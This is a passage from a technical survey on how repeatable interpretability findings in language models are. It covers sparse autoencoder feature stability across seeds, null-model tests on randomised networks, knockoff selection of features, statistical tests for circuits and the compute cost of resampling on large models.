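Rotation within the plane can't explain a figure that low. If 20 learned features were scattered at random over the plane, a given feature would have a neighbour within 45 degrees more than 99% of the time. So either many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane, or the SAEs used far fewer than 20 features to represent it. The experiment shows that crowding features into a plane is enough to make them unstable, but the mechanism looks more complicated than a choice between equally good sets of axes. Gerasimov and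 colleagues say the experiment doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

The stable matches are probably real, although a shared subspace could also produce false ones. If every SAE packs many directions into the same region, a feature might have a neighbour above 0.7 that represents something else. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs for Pythia-70M. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their coefficients. The correlation was at most 0.03 for the second-best match. When they rotated one dictionary at random, no pair reached 0.7.

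The same study found a way to predict stability from a single SAE. The best single predictor was a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.82. Six such statistics together reached 0.87. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although the researchers had expected the reverse. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.82 on Pythia-410M and, after the researchers rescaled the statistics, 0.77 on GPT-2 small. The predictor could help choose which features to check, but its labels come from only three seeds. A feature counted as stable if it matched in both reruns, and two matches out of two give a lower bound of 0.22 on the match rate.

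### More data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of features that met the strict rule from Paulo and Belrose's study. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features across a batch. A ReLU SAE doesn't fix the number of active features and is instead trained with a penalty on large coefficients.

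| Model | SAE type | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Good reconstruction doesn't indicate that the features have settled, because reconstruction converged much earlier than the features did. In one ReLU configuration for Gemma, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved 99.3% of the model's predictive performance, compared with 99.5% for the reference.

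The table probably reflects more than the effect of data. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of optimization steps fixed, but they also used each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. Five million activations fill about 2,400 batches, and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the smaller runs made fewer updates, the table partly reflects shorter training. Two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes also have the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. With different seeds, the overlap might be lower. A second reference SAE with its own seed would show how much agreement is possible at 500 million tokens.

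More data also can't remove every disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on more and more data converge on the same features, but only if all the best solutions share one set of features and training finds one of those solutions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the proportion of features that almost never recur levelled off at about 8%.

### Training for consistency

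The type of SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2, all with 16,384 features.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Recur in at least 95% of runs | Recur in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
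| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |

HierarchicalTopK must reconstruct the activations with several different numbers of active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The more stable autoencoders generally reconstruct less well. JumpReLU has the smallest loss, with 0.008 less explained variance and ten percentage points more stable features.

Archetypal SAEs restrict which features the dictionary can contain. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) grouped an image model's activations into 32,000 clusters and required each feature to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, plus a small correction. The average cosine between matched features from different runs rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, while explained variance fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. But the published code initialises the dictionary with the cluster centres.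 If all runs used the same centres, they also shared a starting point, which would account for some of the agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from the method on text.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among features still in use, the share that met the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features in use in the SAE they examined most closely, so the number of shared features rose less steeply, from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison.

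Their starting figure is also unusually low, with fewer than 10% of unpenalized features having a decoder match above 0.7. Lim and colleagues used the same model and layer with half as many features, and after training on a billion tokens, 64% of those features had a match in both other runs. The penalty may help less when the ordinary SAE is already well trained.

Ensembles combine whole SAEs. Gadgil and colleagues averaged the reconstructions of eight SAEs trained with different seeds, which amounts to joining their dictionaries into one. They also tried boosting, in which each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. They compared both with a single SAE that had as many features as all eight together.

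| Model | Method | Explained variance | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Single large SAE | 0.987 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | Averaging | 0.929 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | Boosting | 0.998 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Single large SAE | 0.948 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Averaging | 0.974 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Boosting | 0.995 | 0.58 |

The stability score overstates how repeatable features are under averaging, because it takes each feature's best match anywhere in four other ensembles, which together contain 32 SAEs. A feature that reappears in only 5% of training runs would have a match in at least one of the 32 about 81% of the time. Averaging leaves the individual SAEs unchanged, so it can't make their features more repeatable. Averaging also fills the dictionary with near-duplicates. In a test of removing gender information from a classifier by deleting 20 features, it worked less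 well than the single large SAE, probably because features similar to the deleted ones remained.

To build a dictionary of recurring features, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE reached nearly the same explained variance as the original with far fewer unstable features. Its feature descriptions scored slightly better (0.85 against 0.82), but it was slightly worse at removing unwanted correlations (0.26 against 0.27). An SAE built from the least repeatable features had worse reconstruction than one trained equally briefly from random weights. The main extra work is training the additional SAEs, and a modest number was enough.

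This is the best evidence that features can be stable without making reconstruction much worse. But during the further training, some of the selected features drifted towards directions that rarely recur, so such directions help with reconstruction.

### Should researchers report a feature that does not recur?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) want consistency between runs to become a standard requirement for SAEs. Their paper, *Position*, is separate from the one on training dynamics with the same short title. They argue that if features change with each retraining, researchers have to interpret them all over again. They also point out that when an SAE is trained on private data, outsiders can't inspect the data, so recurrence is one of the few checks available.

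They consider the goal realistic because TopK SAEs reached an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features on language model activations. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's result than it seems, because the average would also be 0.80 if 60% of features matched perfectly and the other 40% had a cosine of 0.5 with their matches.

Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem that only one dictionary can reconstruct the data perfectly if different combinations of $k$ features always produce different activations and the data cover enough combinations. But for an SAE with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, the number of examples the theorem assumes has more than 360 digits. Fewer may be enough in practice, since their small artificial test succeeded with about a twentieth of the number the theorem assumes for a test of that size. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct perfectly, so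 the theorem doesn't show that a language model's activations have a unique dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose draw the opposite lesson, calling an SAE's features "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". On this view, two SAEs can divide the same space differently, and a feature that only one of them finds can still be informative. Keeping only features with a reappearance probability of at least 0.95 would discard 48% of the GPT-2 dictionary, even though most of the discarded features recur in a good share of runs.

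Recurrence matters most for claims that the model itself has a particular feature. If most retrainings divide the same subspace differently, the evidence supports a claim about the subspace but not about any one direction in it. As with probes, recurrence matters much less for steering or monitoring with one finished SAE.

Even for claims about the model, a feature's absence from a second SAE doesn't mean the model lacks the representation. For example, Paulo and Belrose's second SAE had no feature matching the one for country names in Supreme Court citations. A researcher could label such citations and train probes for them on separate halves of the data. If the two probes agree closely, the model represents these citations along a stable direction despite the missing feature.

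## Can a stable finding still be false?

Resampling reveals only the errors that change from one resample to the next. If $\theta$ is the true value of some quantity, the estimate from resample $b$ is

$$\hat\theta_b = \theta + c + e_b$$

Here $e_b$ is the error particular to that resample, and $c$ is the error that all resamples share. The difference between two resamples is $e_b - e_{b'}$, so $c$ cancels out however large it is. A confounded dataset or a biased method causes a shared error.

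Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth on 500 true and 500 false statements, and the model's activations reflect a statement's length but not its truth. The true statements have 14 words on average and the false ones 10, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. The probe will label a statement true if it has more than about 12 words, and will be right 84% of the time. The difference of 4 words has a standard error of only 0.13, so practically every resample gives the same direction. The probe is also right 84% of the time on held-out statements from the same dataset. On true and false statements of equal length, it would do no better than guessing.

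Resampling whole sources could reveal the problem if the statements came from several sources and only some had the difference in length, but resampling of any kind would not reveal it if every source had that difference.

### Findings in untrained networks

One way to look for shared errors is to analyse a system that can't contain the thing in question. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time, which tested many locations without correcting for their number, found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond.

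*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, where probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and other methods have all produced plausible findings. In the paper's example, some activations of a randomised BERT, an early Google language model, correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. As with the salmon, correcting for the number of tests removes the finding. The harder cases are effects that are far above chance in a trained network but no larger than in a randomised one. This can happen because words like "terrible" can leave a recognisable trace even after passing through random layers, so a probe can predict the label from a network that has learned nothing about sentiment.

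In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model described each feature, and they scored each description by whether a language model could use it to tell which marked words activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the model's input for each occurrence of a word was fresh random noise.

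The features themselves differed between the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the randomised models, it stayed low, so most features probably responded to only one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe, which explains their good scores. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are inadequate, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

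Retraining the SAE would probably not have exposed the problem, because the same tokens appear in every run and could produce the same features. Retraining is more useful for detecting arbitrary feature directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed an SAE's feature directions at random values and trained only the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, the best single feature from such an SAE identified concepts such as sentiment with 0.70 accuracy, the same as in a fully trained SAE. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. But two such SAEs with different seeds would have unrelated directions, so comparing them would show that the directions were arbitrary.

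Korznikov and colleagues also claim that their baselines match trained SAEs on the standard metrics. This is true mainly of the baseline that lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. That baseline explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE and 58% for fixed random directions. But it can still learn a lot, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to that point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, chance would give about 0.02.

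### Running the whole pipeline on a null model

The remedy is to repeat the complete analysis on many systems that lack the mechanism and compare the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets this up as a hypothesis test. The researcher chooses a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the real network and for $B$ randomised ones. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1}$$

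If the real network were just another of the $B$ randomised networks, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among all $B+1$ scores. With 100 randomised networks, a real network that scores higher than all of them therefore has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies the test to three sets of probes, using 100 randomised networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third set predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and they still explained 38% after passing through randomised layers. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than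 the randomised layers, so training added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The comparison has to include every choice the researcher made. Testing 12 layers separately with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. That takes at least 239 randomised networks, so 100 are not enough. Comparing only the best layer's score from each network, real or randomised, takes fewer because it is a single test, and 19 randomised networks are enough for a p-value of 0.05.

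Different null models test different things. Shuffling the labels tests whether the activations predict the labels. The length-based truth probe would pass, because length does predict the labels in that dataset. Randomising the weights tests whether training contributed anything, and the probe would fail if a random network carried length equally well. Randomly rotating the activations, which the paper also lists as a null model, is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match, giving the same accuracy. Rotation is more suitable for claims about individual neurons.

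A significant result rules out only the chosen null model. Training might make statement length easier to read from the activations, and then a truth probe that relied on length would also beat the random networks. Balancing the lengths of true and false statements tests that explanation directly.

### Choosing and testing on the same examples

If none of an SAE's 32,768 features had any relation to sentiment, about 1,640 would pass a test at the 5% level. If the features were independent, the strongest of their correlations with sentiment across 1,000 reviews would typically be about 0.14. If that feature were the only one tested, its p-value would be about 0.00002.

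A bootstrap of the same reviews would confirm this correlation, for the same reason that it overrates the best of many probes, so the feature needs a test on new reviews. A researcher who can't spare the data can shuffle the labels instead, but has to search all 32,768 features again after each shuffle, because testing only the selected feature would not account for the search.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help with correlated features. If one feature responds to praise and another responds to exclamation marks, which often accompany praise, both correlate with positive reviews. Testing them one at a time can't show whether the second adds any information beyond the first.

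### Knockoffs

Knockoffs address this problem and are the main alternative to stability selection. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, count a variable as irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. Their method aims to limit the false discovery rate, whereas stability selection limits the number of false selections.

The method creates an artificial twin, or knockoff, for every variable. The knockoffs must be generated without using the outcome, and swapping any variable with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all variables and knockoffs unchanged.

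1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the variables and their knockoffs together.
2. Measure the importance of each variable, $Z_j$, and of its knockoff, $\tilde Z_j$. In a lasso, these can be the coefficients.
3. Compute $W_j = |Z_j| - |\tilde Z_j|$.
4. Keep every variable with $W_j \ge \tau$.

An irrelevant variable has no advantage over its twin, so its $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of variables with $W_j \le -t$ is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have $W_j \ge t$. For a target rate $q$, the threshold $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ for which

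$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Suppose the values of $W_j$ are 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, −3, 2 and −1, and $q$ is 0.2. At $t = 4$, six values are at least 4 and none is at or below −4, so the ratio is (1 + 0)/6, or 0.17. At $t = 3$, the ratio rises to (1 + 1)/6, or 0.33, and it stays above 0.2 for smaller thresholds. The method therefore keeps the first six variables. Because of the added 1, with a target of 10% the method selects either no variables or at least ten.

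The guarantee holds for any relationship between the variables and the outcome, and for any number of variables, but the researcher has to know the distribution of the variables. Candès and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is plenty of unlabelled data. The requirement suits language models, because a researcher can run as much text as needed through the model and record the activations.

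### 129 features out of 512

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to select features that predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The features came from an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar tested the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. With a lasso-penalized logistic regression and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure kept 129 features. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 carry information about sentiment and 75% do not.

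The second part doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the threshold just because its signal is weak. The paper's figures suggest a higher share. $W_j$ was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for the other 180. If irrelevant features are equally likely to fall on either side of zero, at most about 360 are irrelevant, which leaves at least 150 relevant ones, or 30%.

The first part depends on the quality of the knockoffs. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with the same means and correlations as the features. SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the selected features was active on only 5% of sentences. A normally distributed knockoff is often negative and almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to distinguish from the real feature, and the swapping condition fails. The true error rate may still be close to 10%, since a logistic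 regression depends heavily on the means and correlations, which match. A simulation could check this by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few known features and counting the false selections.

Filtering features by activity is less of a problem for the error rate, because it doesn't use the labels. But it limits the result to the 512 features that were kept, which are only 1.6% of the dictionary. A rare feature that responds strongly to sarcasm would probably not be among them. A selected feature may also have been selected because it correlates with one of the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out. It counts as a correct discovery relative to the 512, but it might add no information if the excluded feature were included.

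Two of the paper's supporting figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The average $W_j$ of the selected features was 5.4 times the average $|W_j|$ of the rest, and Enkhbayar treats a ratio of 2 to 3 as the usual threshold. But the method selects features for their high $W_j$, so some separation is inevitable. The top quarter of values from a single normal distribution centred on zero would give a ratio of about 2. The paper also reports a training accuracy of 77.4%, which the main text attributes to the model with all 512 features and their knockoffs. With those 1,024 inputs and 4,096 sentences, an ordinary least-squares classifier would get about 72% of its training examples right even if the labels were random.

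Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method finds associations, not causes. The labels came from human readers, so the result shows which features predict human judgements, but not whether Pythia uses those features. Ablating the selected features and measuring the change in the model's output would test that.

### Knockoffs vary too

Knockoffs are drawn at random, so two runs on identical data can select different features. Enkhbayar used a single seed. The weakest selected feature had a $W_j$ of 0.158 and the strongest rejected one had 0.157, so another draw could easily select the second and reject the first.

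Derandomised knockoffs, a method by the statisticians Ren, Wei and Candès, deal with this by borrowing the selection frequency. The researcher generates many sets of knockoffs for the same data, runs the selection with each set and keeps the variables selected in a large enough share of the runs. Suppose each run selects at most one irrelevant variable on average. The selection frequencies of all irrelevant variables then add up to at most 1 on average, so the expected number with a frequency of 50% or more is at most 2. A bound on the false discovery rate doesn't carry over as simply, and later versions of the method combine the runs differently to preserve it.

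These frequencies measure only the variation from the knockoffs. A feature that passes in every run on the same 4,096 sentences could still fail on new ones. Stability selection varies the sentences but has no knockoffs to compare features with, so it can keep picking a feature that is only correlated with the relevant ones. Subsampling the sentences and drawing new knockoffs for each subsample would vary both. Neither method can help if the dataset is confounded. If positive reviews in the sample are longer, a length feature predicts the label, and both methods should select it.

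### Testing a fixed circuit

Once a researcher has settled on a circuit, the question changes from whether the search would find it again to whether it has the properties claimed for it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed three strict tests for this:

- The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
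- With the circuit knocked out, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The three tests were applied to six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, so the correct circuit was known. Both passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed the second and third tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the third. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than in GPT-2 small failed all three. About half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect object identification circuit, could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

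Those two circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges. Random circuits are a useful null model because they show how much faithfulness a circuit could get from size alone.

A circuit passes the first two strict tests if the data don't show a problem, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often a flawed circuit would pass. The first test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass. A better test would require evidence that the average difference is smaller than a stated tolerance, so that more data would make it easier for a good circuit to pass.

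### Watching the results come in

Researchers often look at results while an evaluation is running and stop when the answer seems clear. Ordinary tests and confidence intervals aren't valid when used this way. If a researcher tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

Asiaee replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. The researcher can therefore stop sampling at any point, for any reason. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes. After 2,000 prompts, its margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a similar interval that is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance.

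A second version is based on betting. To test whether the average score could be $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new score $Y_t$, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\bigr)$$

The gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing $Y_t$. If the true average is $m$, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The interval therefore excludes every $m$ against which the gambler has reached 20 units. For example, if every score is 0.97, a stake of 0.5 against $m = 0.90$ multiplies the gambler's money by 1.035 with each prompt, so the gambler reaches 20 units after 88 prompts.

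Asiaee used both versions on circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Each test copied the activations of the circuit's heads from an intact prompt into a corrupted one and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. For a circuit of 13 heads, the average recovery was 0.972. The betting version needed 102 prompts to establish that this average was above 0.90, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

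A circuit with only three name mover heads had a recovery of 0.964. The activations of those heads on the intact prompt already contain the results of all the earlier heads that determine which name to copy. The interval is therefore correct for recovery, but it doesn't show that three heads perform the task. Asiaee also limits each recovery score to between 0 and 1, so a circuit that restored three times the original preference on every prompt would get a perfect score.

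The choice of intervention can matter more than the width of the interval. In a small image classifier, Asiaee compared a simplified version of one layer with the original by swapping some of the layer's internal values for those from another image. The two networks agreed 98% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are valid, but they support different claims, so a researcher has to state the type and strength of the intervention along with the result.

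A confidence sequence corrects for repeated looks at the data, but not for shared templates, prompts that helped find the circuit, or selection. If a researcher tests 20 circuits and reports the best, each circuit's confidence sequence needs an error rate of 0.25% to keep the reported interval's error rate within 5%.

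## What does resampling cost on the largest models?

Repeating an analysis 100 times costs 100 times as much only if every repetition has to run the model again. Often it doesn't. If the analysis gives each prompt its own scores and then averages them, a researcher can run the model once, store the scores and redo only the averaging for each resample. With $C_m$ for the cost of running the model on all the prompts and $C_r$ for the cost of everything afterwards, $B$ resamples then cost

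$$C_m + B\,C_r \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad B\,(C_m + C_r)$$

The saving is large when $C_r$ is small, as it is for averaging, but mostly disappears when the later step is a long search or training run.

### Running the model once

Anani and colleagues timed both approaches for their voting method. Each run found the circuit for one image class in ResNet-101 on a single consumer graphics card.

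| Resamples | Rerunning the model each time | Storing the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 100 | 101 s | 1.0 s |
| 500 | 504 s | 1.6 s |
| 1,000 | 1,007 s | 2.4 s |

With stored scores, each resample beyond the first 100 adds only about 1.6 milliseconds, compared with one second for a full rerun. The paper describes the total running time as independent of the number of resamples in practice, though it rises slightly. These timings are for a vision model with 3,840 channels, so they don't show how long the same vote would take over the edges of a large language model.

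For language models, it is easier to count passes through the network. Méloux and colleagues put the cost of exact patching at two forward passes for every edge and every example. With the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 100 prompts, that is

$$2 \times 32{,}491 \times 100 \approx 6.5 \text{ million}$$

The unpatched run is the same for every edge, so an implementation that reuses it needs only about half as many forward passes. Gradient methods need far fewer. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has. A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so EAP-IG with five blends takes about as much computation as 17 forward passes per prompt, or 1,700 for 100 prompts.

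These methods all score each prompt separately, so a researcher who has kept the scores can draw 100 bootstrap resamples without running the model again. Méloux and colleagues reran the full pipeline for each of their 100 resamples, which is feasible for a model with a billion parameters but quickly becomes impractical for slower analyses. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), finding circuits of transcoder features for 2,000 prompts took about 24 hours on one GPU with gradient methods and about 200 hours when ablating one feature at a time. Rerunning even the faster version 100 times would take about 100 days.

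Reusing stored scores gives exact results only if each prompt's score depends on that prompt alone. It doesn't when the replacement activation is an average over the dataset, because resampling changes the average and therefore every score. Methods that vary only the analyst's settings can also reuse stored results. Parekh pruned one attribution graph in several ways, and the whole procedure added 0.19 seconds, or 5.5%, to the attribution run.

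Measuring how well the resampled circuits work requires running each one on the test prompts. Testing 100 different circuits on 100 prompts takes 10,000 forward passes, about six times as many as EAP-IG needed to score the edges. Likewise, recomputing an average steering direction takes almost no compute, but testing each new direction requires running the model with it. If the claim is about one finished circuit or direction, the researcher can test it once and resample the stored test results.

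### Storing scores for 150 million edges

On the largest models, storage becomes the main difficulty. Consider an illustrative model with 100 layers, each with 100 attention heads and one MLP block (the other main type of transformer component). Every head has three inputs, and each input can receive the output of every component in earlier layers. The average head has about 5,000 such components before it, so the heads alone have about

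$$10{,}000 \times 3 \times 5{,}000 = 150 \text{ million}$$

incoming edges. The other components add less than 1%. The model has 70 times as many heads as GPT-2 small but 4,600 times as many edges, because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components.

At 4 bytes per score, storing the scores for 1,000 prompts would take 600 GB, compared with 0.13 GB for GPT-2 small. That fits on a disk but not in the memory of one GPU. Resampling adds little arithmetic, about as much as running one more prompt. Averaging the scores for 100 resamples takes about 15 trillion multiplications. If each head's output has 128 numbers, the model has roughly 200 billion parameters, and one forward and backward pass on a 20-token prompt takes about 12 trillion multiplications.

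Calculating the edge scores takes more computation than either. The number of passes in EAP doesn't depend on the number of edges, but each edge needs its own dot product at every token. For 150 million edges and 20 tokens, that comes to about 38 trillion multiplications per prompt, three times as many as the passes require.

The Poisson bootstrap avoids storing individual scores. In an ordinary resample of a large dataset, a given prompt has a 37% chance of not appearing, a 37% chance of appearing once and an 18% chance of appearing twice. This count closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and the Poisson bootstrap draws each prompt's count independently from that distribution.

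1. Set up 100 running totals for each edge, one per resample.
2. Score a prompt and draw 100 counts for it.
3. Add the prompt's scores to each running total, multiplied by the count for that resample.
4. Discard the scores and go on to the next prompt.
5. Divide each total by the sum of its counts.

The 100 totals take 60 GB, a tenth of the storage for the individual scores. The resamples now vary in size, but with 1,000 prompts the standard deviation is only about 32, and the final division largely corrects for this variation. With 15 templates as the sampling units, the standard deviation is almost 4, so a resample might contain 11 templates or 19.

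The larger drawback of discarding the individual scores is that researchers must run the model again to replace the mean with a median, cluster the prompts or resample templates instead of prompts.

When prompts are built from templates, a bootstrap over templates is a better option. It keeps or drops all of a template's prompts together, so it needs only the total score for each template. With 15 templates, these totals take 9 GB, and the researcher can then draw any number of resamples from them. The storage saving shrinks as the number of templates grows, and at 100 templates the totals take as much space as the running totals of the Poisson bootstrap.

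### Searching or training again

Stored scores don't help with ACDC, because a resample can change an early decision about an edge, which can then change all the later ones. Learned masks, which use training to decide which edges to keep, must be retrained for each resample.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) compares these methods with EAP on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using 200 examples and one H100 GPU. The paper measures faithfulness by KL divergence, which is zero when the circuit gives the same output probabilities as the full model. The table's times for 100 resamples are extrapolated from the single runs.

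| Method | One run | 100 resamples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 21 s | under a minute with stored scores | 3.47 |
| Learned masks | 46 minutes | 77 hours | 0.25 |
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 522 hours | 0.92 |

EAP takes by far the least compute to resample, but its circuits were the least faithful. A researcher with a fixed compute budget may have to choose between measuring the stability of a poor circuit precisely and that of a better one roughly.

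Smaller subsamples reduce the running time of some methods but not others. Doubling the examples from 200 to 400 roughly doubled ACDC's running time, so 100 half-samples should take about half as long as 100 bootstrap resamples. The time for learned masks rose by only 6%, because the number of training steps was fixed. With 100,000 examples, one run of learned masks took 51 minutes, compared with 3.4 hours for EAP. But 100 resamples would take about 85 hours with learned masks and little more than 3.4 hours with EAP if its scores were stored.

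Bayat Makou and colleagues used a faster implementation of ACDC to find their 75 Pythia circuits and still needed about 736 GPU-hours, 289 for choosing thresholds and 447 for circuit discovery. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced these models, reports 510 GPU-hours for training the smallest model and 4,830 for the one with a billion parameters. The longest single ACDC run, on the billion-parameter model, took 3.5 hours. Repeating that run on 100 resamples would take 350 GPU-hours, about 7% of the GPU-hours used to train the model.

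That figure is for a fixed threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose theirs by trying 11 values on one dataset for each model. A bootstrap of the full procedure would repeat that choice, so each resample would need at least 11 runs instead of one.

When each run takes this much compute, it makes sense to do fewer of them. Shah and Samworth's worst-case bound for complementary pairs holds for any number of splits, so ten splits (20 runs) give the same limit on low-probability edges as 50 splits (100 runs). But the selection frequencies become less precise with fewer runs. A frequency of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 independent runs and 7 with 20.

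Larger models don't need many more runs. Anani and colleagues calculate that certifying channels that appear in every run takes between 53 and 154 runs for thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, after correcting for all 3,840 channels. The required runs grow only with the logarithm of the number of components. By the same reasoning, 150 million edges would require about 100 more runs than 3,840 channels at a threshold of 0.9.

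Methods that train a small part on top of a fixed model fall between the two extremes. A probe needs a new fit for each resample, but the model has to run only once. In the illustrative model, one activation vector per prompt takes 51 kilobytes, so 100,000 prompts need about 5 GB. Some interventions need the model to run while they train. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), one gradient pass over 400 examples took about 40 seconds on a billion-parameter Pythia model, while training a one-dimensional intervention took about two minutes per layer. For a single layer, 100 resamples would take about 40 seconds with the gradient method, if the researchers stored the scores, and more than three hours with the trained intervention.

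SAEs are harder to resample because training them also takes substantial computation. Training one with $m$ features on $d$-dimensional activations takes about $6dm$ multiplications per token, or 77 billion for a million features and 12,800 dimensions. Running the illustrative model up to its middle layer takes about 98 billion per token. Five SAEs with different seeds can be trained on the same activations while the model produces them, which takes about 45% less total computation than five separate runs. The reduction is smaller for larger dictionaries and can be greater for TopK SAEs, which can skip much of the computation for inactive features.

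Poisson counts would also let the text vary between these SAEs. Each SAE would draw its own count for every document and skip the document if the count is zero. This needs no stored activations, but all the SAEs have to fit in memory at once.

Retraining the model itself takes far more compute. One training run took 7,120 GPU-hours for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and 72,300 for the one with 12 billion. Few researchers could afford to train the larger model even five times.

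### Approximations and what they give up

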